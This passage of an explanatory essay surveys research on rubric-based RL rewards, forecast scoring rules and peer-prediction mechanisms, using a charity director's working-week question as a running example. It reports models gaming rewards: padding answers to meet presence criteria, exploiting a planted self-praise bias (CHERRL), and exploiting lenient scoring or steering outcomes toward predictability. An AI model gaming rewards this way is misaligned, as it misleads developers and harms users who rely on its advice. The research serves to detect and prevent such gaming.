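This works because the model was already good at following criteria it could see. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the medical rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak verifier never raised the score for ordinary answers above 0.38. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's own score rose until the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. In the weak medical runs, stopping when the gap peaked would have preserved up to about two percentage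 points of the panel's score, a modest gain for little extra effort.

The gap can only show whether a model is getting better at satisfying the rubric. In both runs with the strong verifier, it kept closing until the end, so it gave no warning of the next problem.

### Higher marks for worse answers

For the strong medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Verification had mostly worked, in that the trained model did satisfy more of the criteria, but its answers had got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover. The judges without the rubric rated both models from 1 to 7:

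| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one. In medicine the drop was less than half as large, and in science it was 0.31 points instead of 1.65.

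Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics is the cause. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. Listing every way a reply to the director could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

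The team followed the same prompt through training and found that answers that met more presence criteria also contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false hardly changed with presence scores, so false claims seem to have increased because the model made many more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the imbalance causes the decline. Each configuration had only one training run, and nobody retrained a model with the weights rebalanced. The explanation is consistent with the result for HealthBench's own criteria, where 22.5% of the weight concerns absence and the overall rating fell by only 0.24, but the two sets of criteria also differ in other ways.

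The prompt for the judges without a rubric asked them to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Those are sensible standards for advice, but they count against long answers, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. Judges without a rubric can also disagree with each other. In similar experiments for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges from different companies compared untrained and rubric-trained models on science questions. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. In medicine both preferred the untrained model, but in creative writing both strongly preferred the trained one, so the reversal doesn't occur in every field.

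### Making criteria count together

That study offers a different explanation for the medical result: the problem comes from adding the marks up. A correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance may score no higher than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. Before any training, the team edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

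Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ordinary weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

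The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. If the first two criteria in the charity's rubric formed a group, reply A would keep its 72%, but reply B would fall to 50% because it explains the helpline cover without warning about short trials, and so would lose credit for the explanation.

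ProRubric raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the HealthBench score to 35.0. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing. This is stronger evidence about causes than Mahmoud and colleagues have, because only the method of combining the marks changed. It also fits the earlier finding that all-or-nothing rewards for factual accuracy resist padding better than partial credit. But 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1, so most of the damage has some other cause or needs a stronger fix. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same data, without RL, scored higher than the untrained model.

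### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula but makes the criteria less predictable by removing a random 30% to 50% of them from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look "well-organized", then raises the reward only some of the time.

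The team trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Benchmark and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
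| ResearchQA, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across the model sizes tested, dropout improved scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, a developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the right moment would have finished 10 points ahead of one who used dropout and kept going. Dropout costs nothing extra, but finding the right moment to stop requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training verifier, so developers can't always afford it.

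Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant, Block Dropout, removes similar criteria together and did better in both fields at every model size. The opposite approach, putting more weight on the criteria that best separate a model's answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine). Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

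The stronger judge in these tests still marked answers against a rubric and was itself a model. Dropout also never adds a criterion. If a rubric for the charity has no criterion for the length of the trials, hiding half of the rubric at a time won't make the model mention their length.

### Finding the missing criteria

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such gaps before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a second model confirms that the flaw is real. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a fourth checks that the revision hasn't spoiled the valid criteria. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital. For the charity,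 a flawed answer that meets every criterion might be reply B with a suitable turnover figure and no mention of the third year.

With hardly any extra criteria, the repaired rubrics correctly identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, 3.1 points more than the best rival method and 7 points more than rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. When the team trained three small models on the rubrics, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its lead held when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting, which suggests less padding. This is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the team didn't track a stronger judge's score throughout training, which the dropout study did.

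*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows why some such test is needed. It is a set of 169 impossible tasks, each with a packet of evidence and a list of what an honest answer may and may not claim. The director's question about the third year is similar, because the trials can't support a confident answer. On 45 cases chosen as a stress test, every rubric-writing model produced rubrics that an adversarial answer could exploit at least 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed the list of permitted claims were never exploited. The exact rates mean little by themselves, because they depend on how the final checker is set up. Changing that set-up moved the rate for one model's rubrics from 33.3% to 75.6%, with the same answers and marks.

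A developer can also add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pairs of answers to each question, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. A second model listed the differences and turned the important ones into new criteria, about eight per question. This can catch habits that nobody foresaw, such as a model praising its own answer. A sentence like "The following advice is the most relevant" often leads a verifier to mark the advice as relevant.

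The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed, human-written rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues also proved that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so finding each important criterion lowers that limit. But the model that writes the new criteria must base them only on the answers it is given, not on its own knowledge, so if neither answer warns that the trials were short, the rubric won't include that warning as a criterion.

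### Planting a bias on purpose

Real verifiers have many biases, which makes it hard to tell when a model has started to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment with a known bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The model trains on the total, and the researchers can track the two scores separately.

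A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It took 68 training steps to start adding blessings to health advice and 460 to start praising itself. The model usually learned to add a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training was reinforcing it anyway. This is a concern for advice, because good answers often do have a confident tone or a neat list of steps.

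Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the planted bias and 36.1 after training with it. In a parallel run on instruction-following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, against 33.3 for the model trained without the bias. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

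CHERRL can also test detectors, because it fixes a reference point for when the exploitation began. An AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs, without seeing the bonus, placed the start within 20 steps of that point on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The agent detects exploitation but doesn't correct it, and it has been tested on only one planted bias at a time.

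## Scoring forecasts when the outcome arrives

If the advice to the charity's director includes predictions, a developer can wait and score them against what happens. The outcome can show that everyone involved was wrong, whereas a rubric can reward only what its author thought of.

### Turning advice into forecasts

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, an amount and a *resolution rule* for deciding whether the event happened. Nobody can score "A four-day week should help you keep your staff", because it gives no date or amount. A usable version would be: "There is a 70% chance that staff turnover at the charity will stay below 10% in 2027, counting every permanent employee who leaves for any reason, according to the payroll." With 40 permanent staff, turnover stays below 10% only if no more than three leave. If two resign and two retire, the event has not happened, though it would have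 under a rule that ignored retirements.

Language models can write forecasting questions in bulk. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one to generate questions from news articles. Each question came with some background, a source of truth, a resolution date and an answer format. One question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 and named the parliament's official announcement as the source.

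### Scores that reward honest probabilities

With a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common one is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a model believes that the chance of low turnover is 0.7, reporting 0.7 costs an average of

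0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

while reporting 1.0 costs 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects to pay

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and the second is the penalty for misreporting, here 0.09. Some natural-looking scores reward misreporting instead. If the loss were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, a model that believed the probability was 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so it would learn to exaggerate.

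Separating good forecasters from bad ones with a proper score takes many questions. On events that have a 70% chance of happening, someone who always says 70% beats someone who always says 50% by only 0.04 per question on average, and scores worse whenever the event doesn't happen. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. One year of results at one charity is therefore very little evidence about which of two advisers was better.

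A *market scoring rule* extends the idea to a group. Each person sees the current probability, may change it, and is paid the resulting improvement in the score once the outcome is known. Moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, the average gain is 0.04. Repeating the current probability earns nothing, so forecasters are paid only for improving on it. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so a sponsor who starts the market at 0.5 pays at most 0.25 in total.

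### Training on real outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes would have let the model memorise the outcomes.

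The usual RL step of dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, 0.9 scores better by 0.19, so 0.9 has the better average score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training favours 1.0 nine times out of ten. Removing the division cut the share of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the range from 39.3% to 7.9%. It also made some answers drift into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese, and Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for that.

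Their best model also trained on 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market price scored 0.151.

Yes-or-no questions are a noisy source of reward, since a model with bad reasoning will often guess right. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained mainly on questions with short free-form answers, such as names. They generated 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 articles and kept 52,183 of the questions. The model gives its best guess and its estimate *q* of the probability that the guess is correct. Its Brier-style reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct guess and −*q*² for a wrong one.

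When the model reports *q* honestly, that reward averages *q*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages only 0.01, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding 1 for every correct guess raises the average for the same guess to 0.11. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, reporting *q* honestly still gives the highest average reward. With the bonus, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Its confidence also became more accurate on tests unrelated to forecasting, including SimpleQA. That matters for advice because a director needs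 to know how far to trust every statement, not just forecasts.

While these models learned from past events, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening the system issued 500 questions, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on a given day would fall within a two-degree range. The models had to search the web before answering. The next evening the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days of training. (A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) However, an average of 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the next evening, and the system discarded them.

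In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model also learned to search, but on 2,113 past Polymarket questions with filters to hide later information. Its average calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it made fewer searches. Afifi and colleagues report that it beat every frontier model they tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. That gap is too small to rank the two models on 265 questions, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than both. The questions were difficult because the team had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored about 0.189.

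A developer can reduce the noise by training towards the market price instead of the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy replaced each correct answer with either 100 or 0 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. In one of two runs, the model trained this way ended up closer to one trained on the true answers, and in the other it ended up closer to one rewarded only for the right format. Levy then used market prices to train on real events. A later post, *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, describes switching from prices back to outcomes because prices introduced limits and biases, although they made training more stable. Training towards prices also doesn't reward a model for finding information that traders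 have missed, and it can't be used for questions that have no market, such as turnover at a 40-person charity.

### Correct forecasts from bad reasoning

An example transcript from Afifi and colleagues shows how little a single outcome reveals about reasoning. The question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do if elected as an uncertainty, although the election was already over. It gave a probability of 20%, and because no meeting took place, it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

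*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by frontier models at 30 live questions for reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes of probability. The models predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with these errors as in attempts without them. With only 30 questions, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it does show that a forecast can score well on a single question without good reasoning.

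Chai and colleagues therefore rewarded the reasoning instead of the outcome. A judge marks each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, and the reward is −1 if the stage contains a serious fault such as an invented fact. On 126 later Polymarket questions, the resulting 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.147 (lower is better), against 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the human reference. Most of the gain came before RL, from a better way of keeping notes and training on example transcripts, which brought the score down to 0.162. RL with the rubric reward then lowered it to 0.147 with one algorithm but only to 0.160 with another. This reward shares the weaknesses of other rubrics, but it leaves the outcomes as a test that the model has never trained on.

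### How models compare with people and markets

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best human ones on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the 2026 results.

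ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favour quick access to data over judgement, and that frequent testing gives some system a chance to pass by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Wilson's results, which compare people and bots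 directly, also make parity hard to dismiss.

Market prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 did worse than that price. None beat it by a margin that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Access to the price can also hide differences in skill. When Afifi and colleagues withheld it, the frontier models' Brier scores got worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest improvement they measured from training. A high score on questions with a visible price is therefore weak evidence that a model could help the charity's director, who has no price to consult.

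Success on ordinary questions may not extend to unusual ones either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander notes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Better scores without better advice

A model that chooses its own forecasts can lower its Brier score by choosing easy ones. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0099 for an event with a 99% chance of happening and 0.21 for one with a 70% chance. In its reply to the director, the model could therefore leave out turnover and predict that the charity will still exist next month. Someone else should choose the questions, or the score should measure improvement over a simple baseline, as a market scoring rule does. Baselines can do surprisingly well. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*,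 training raised a model's tournament score from 38.6 to 45.8, where higher is better, but forecasting 18.8% for every question, the rate of "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

Leaked outcomes are a more serious problem for training on past events. A model may have read about the event in its training text. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably, because it can't identify when it learned something. Search engines can leak outcomes even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search result about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Questions can also contain their own answers. Chandak and colleagues found the exact answer in over 40% of the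 questions they had selected, and a model trained with such leaks left in became worse at forecasting.

The choice of questions can also leak outcomes, though less obviously. Suppose a developer in June 2027 collects resolved questions about whether turnover at various charities will reach 10% by the end of the year. All of them will have resolved "yes", because none can resolve "no" until the year ends. A model trained on them can learn that the answer to "Will this happen by December?" is usually yes. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions that had been due to close before they built the dataset. Live training, as in FutureWorld, prevents the model from seeing the outcome, but discarding a third of the questions could still favour events that get reported promptly.

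Loose resolution rules let the person who settles a question decide the score. If a model predicts that "morale will hold up", the director who settles the question can find evidence for it in almost any year. Chandak and colleagues' checks rejected 60% of candidate questions, most of them because the source article didn't clearly establish the answer. A model that writes its own resolution rules has an incentive to make them easy to satisfy.

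The score for a missing answer matters too. Turtel and colleagues gave a malformed or missing forecast a penalty of 1 in training but 0.25 in testing, the same as for saying 50%. An overconfident model can gain from the lenient testing rule. If it says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.33, so it would score better by giving an unreadable answer. A well-calibrated model can't gain this way, because its expected penalty is never above 0.25. Afifi and colleagues gave a non-answer a training reward of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for saying 50%, and submissions rose from 79% to almost 100%. That increase doesn't show that the model knows more about the world.

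Finally, developers prefer questions that resolve soon. FutureWorld's questions resolve the next day and Afifi and colleagues' resolve within 90 days, while the charity's director asked about three years. A model can forecast a day ahead well by finding the latest report, but that report helps little in predicting the third year of a new working pattern. Early results can also mislead, for example if staff stay for the first six months because the extra day off is new. Chandak and colleagues tested predictions up to 2028, but only for consistency with one another.

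### Forecasts that depend on a decision

The director needs two forecasts, one for each working week. Even if both are correct, comparing them may not show what the change would do. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of markets that forecast mortality with and without a health intervention. Forecast mortality may be higher with the intervention even if it saves lives, because politicians may introduce it only when mortality is already high.

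The same can happen with the four-day week. Suppose that half of all charities have restless staff, and that these are the ones most likely to make the change:

| Charities | Share that change | Chance of low turnover with the change | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless staff | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Contented staff | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Correct conditional forecast, staff mood unknown | – | 54% | 75% |

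The four-day week helps both groups, but the correct forecasts are 54% for charities that adopt it and 75% for those that don't. A proper scoring rule rewards exactly these forecasts, so a model trained on it would make the four-day week look harmful. If the model were given the mood of the staff, its forecasts would show the benefit. Alexander describes a similar proposal, in which an AI makes forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and then varies only the decision. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

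Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv to test conditional forecasts. In this strategy game, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what follows. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

In a *decision market*, the organiser runs a market in conditional forecasts for each option, chooses an option based on the predictions, and cancels the bets on the others. This gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose the market puts the chance of low turnover at 0.9 with a four-day week and 0.7 with a five-day week, but one forecaster knows that the four-day figure should be 0.6 and that the five-day figure is right. If the forecaster reports 0.6 for the four-day week, the charity keeps five days, the bet on four days is cancelled, and the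 forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster reports 0.71 instead, the charity switches to four days, which is the worse option, and the forecaster earns an average of 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078 under the Brier-based market rule.

As Srinivasan and colleagues note, the organiser of these markets must choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance. Dividing each payment by the probability of choosing the option taken then removes the reason to lie. If the charity takes the better-looking option 95% of the time, the honest report of 0.6 earns an average of 0.09 and the false report still earns 0.078. Random choice also lets the organiser separate the effect of the change from the reasons for making it. But the charity would have to accept a 5% chance of adopting the option that looks worse, and few directors would agree to that. A developer could instead score forecasts on the results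 of randomised trials, although few trials of shorter working hours exist.

### Advice that changes its own outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome when it is given to someone who can act on it. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance that the helpline manager will resign this year. The director offers the manager better hours, and the manager stays. The warning was useful, but its Brier penalty is 0.64, whereas a forecast of 20% would have received only 0.04 if the manager had stayed anyway. There may be no accurate number to give. If a forecast of 80% leads the director to act and lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads the director to do nothing and leaves it at 80%, both forecasts are wrong. The model could instead give a conditional forecast, such as "80% if you do nothing", but nobody can score it if the director acts.

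The model can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. An honest forecast incurs an average penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), which falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. Advice certain to drive staff away therefore scores as well as advice certain to keep them, provided that the model predicts the result. Rewarding a model for its forecasts about people it advises encourages it to recommend whatever has the most predictable consequences.

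*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need methods. The training runs on past events avoid this feedback because the events were over before the model made its forecasts. FutureWorld's models avoid it in forecasting the weather in Dallas because they couldn't affect the weather. A developer could prevent it for forecasts about the charity by keeping them from the director until the year is over. The score would then measure how well the model understands the charity, but the director would have to make decisions without the forecasts.

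## Scoring answers against those of other respondents

Nobody will observe how many of the charity's staff would have stayed under the other working week. A developer can still ask several respondents and reward each one based on how its answer relates to the others' answers. Economists designed this method, called *peer prediction*, for people, and researchers have recently tried it on language models.

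### From matching answers to predicting them

The simplest version, *output agreement*, rewards two respondents when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 for a game in which two players labelled the same image. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates its flaw with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species still has reason to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise it. Output agreement rewards guessing what most people will say, so it discourages respondents from using specialist knowledge.

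Suppose the charity's director asks several consultants whether staff turnover tends to climb back in the third year of a four-day week. Each has followed one employer. All of them initially think there is a 10% chance that such rebounds are common. If rebounds are common, each consultant has an 80% chance of having seen one, and if they are not, the chance is 20%. A consultant who has seen a rebound should put the chance that a given colleague has seen one at only 38%. If the colleagues answer honestly, this consultant does better under output agreement by answering "no", which will match a given colleague's answer 62% of the time.

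Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 by treating each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. "Yes" counts as a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague has a 38% chance of saying "yes". "No" counts as a forecast of 22%, the chance a consultant who had seen no rebound would give. The organiser then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a consultant who has seen a rebound expects a penalty of 0.237 for saying "yes" and 0.265 for saying "no", so the honest answer has the lower expected penalty even though most colleagues will disagree.

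The organiser has to know the 10%, 80% and 20% in advance, which is a demanding requirement. The consultants can also lower their penalties by agreeing to say "no" whatever they have seen. Each then gets a penalty of about 0.05, compared with an average of 0.19 if everyone is honest.

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) can be used without knowing the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of respondents who gave it and *y* is the geometric average of the predicted shares. Accurate predictions earn a further reward. If 30% of consultants say "yes" when the average prediction was 15%, each "yes" scores ln 2, or 0.69, and each "no" scores about −0.19. Consultants do better by answering honestly because those who have seen a rebound have reason to think rebounds are more common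 than their colleagues expect. The method needs a large group and still assumes that everyone started from the same prior. Lehmann notes that respondents can still gain by colluding.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues combined peer prediction with a market scoring rule, so that the respondents also pool what they know into a single forecast. Their *self-resolving market* has four steps:

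1. The organiser announces a starting probability.
2. Respondents arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds some private information and reports a new probability.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
4. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The last *k* respondents get a flat fee, and everyone before them gets a payment for moving the forecast closer to the last one.

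Setting α to 1/(*T* + *k*) gives an average of about *T* respondents whose pay depends on their forecasts. If the previous forecast was *p*, the new one is *q* and the last one is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the market is estimating the chance that a four-day week would keep more of the charity's staff for three years. The forecast before yours is 0.5, yours is 0.7 and the final one is 0.8. You receive 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.167, whether or not the four-day week would keep more staff. If the organiser could apply the same logarithmic rule to the real outcome, you would gain 0.336 if the four-day week kept more staff and lose 0.511 if it didn't. If the market's final forecast were 0.4, you would lose 0.172, even if the four-day week would keep more staff.

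The flat fee is there because the last respondent has seen your forecast and may believe it. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 0.5 and the first respondent's information implies 0.49. Different information would have implied 0.99. The second respondent knows almost nothing, so if the first falsely reports 0.99, the second follows, and the lie increases the first respondent's payment by about 0.64.

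The remedy is to put enough independently informed people between a respondent and the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between a respondent's belief and the last forecast that respondent should expect, and the limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional person. If everyone's information is as strong as the consultants' (80% against 20%), then by their formula, 21 people in between are enough to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. With weaker information (60% against 40%), the same guarantee requires 149 people.

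### What the truthfulness theorem promises

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium of this market, which means that no respondent can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The theorem assumes that

- respondents are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about one another,
- they start from the same prior,
- different pieces of information lead to different beliefs,
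- their private information is independent once the truth is given,
- everyone knows at least a little, and nobody's information is decisive.

Independence given the truth is a hard condition for advice to meet. Two consultants who read the same press release do not meet it, because a mistake in the release misleads both. Consultants who followed different employers may come close.

The theorem also allows other equilibria. If everyone repeats the starting probability, nobody can gain by being the only one to deviate. This *uninformative equilibrium* pays nothing, so it is less tempting than the consultants' agreement to say "no". If everyone reports the reverse of their belief, such as 30% when they believe 70%, they earn exactly as much as by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that people would coordinate on this. There is a more dangerous equilibrium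 if the organiser compares each forecast with the one a fixed, even number of steps later, because respondents can then alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited payments. Comparing every forecast with the same final forecast prevents this.

So the theorem shows that respondents have no incentive to lie if they expect others to be honest, but it doesn't predict that they will be honest. Srinivasan and colleagues called experiments the most important next step.

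### How people respond to these incentives

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-based payment schemes and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. In a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that honesty took no effort, which favours the flat fee. But reinforcement learning also has many rounds, so a model trained with peer-based rewards could learn to coordinate on dishonest answers too.

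Karger and colleagues had better results in 2021. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of superforecasters. This group was significantly more accurate than people who were not rewarded for accuracy, and only slightly less accurate than people scored on outcomes. However, the superforecasters were themselves scored on real outcomes, so the experiment does not show what happens when ordinary respondents predict only one another.

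Researchers testing Bayesian truth serum usually assure participants that honesty pays best without explaining the scoring. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who actually had to donate gave 44%, those asked hypothetically said 77%, and those asked hypothetically but told that honesty paid best said 47%. This shows that the assurance affects answers, but it doesn't test the payment formula. In another of their experiments, participants who saw their running scores without any assurance claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the experiment went on. Lehmann counts this as evidence for the mechanism itself.

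Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained their payment rule in full. Participants could do extra unpaid work to learn which of two boxes was correct. Those betting on one another's answers did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those betting on the real answer.

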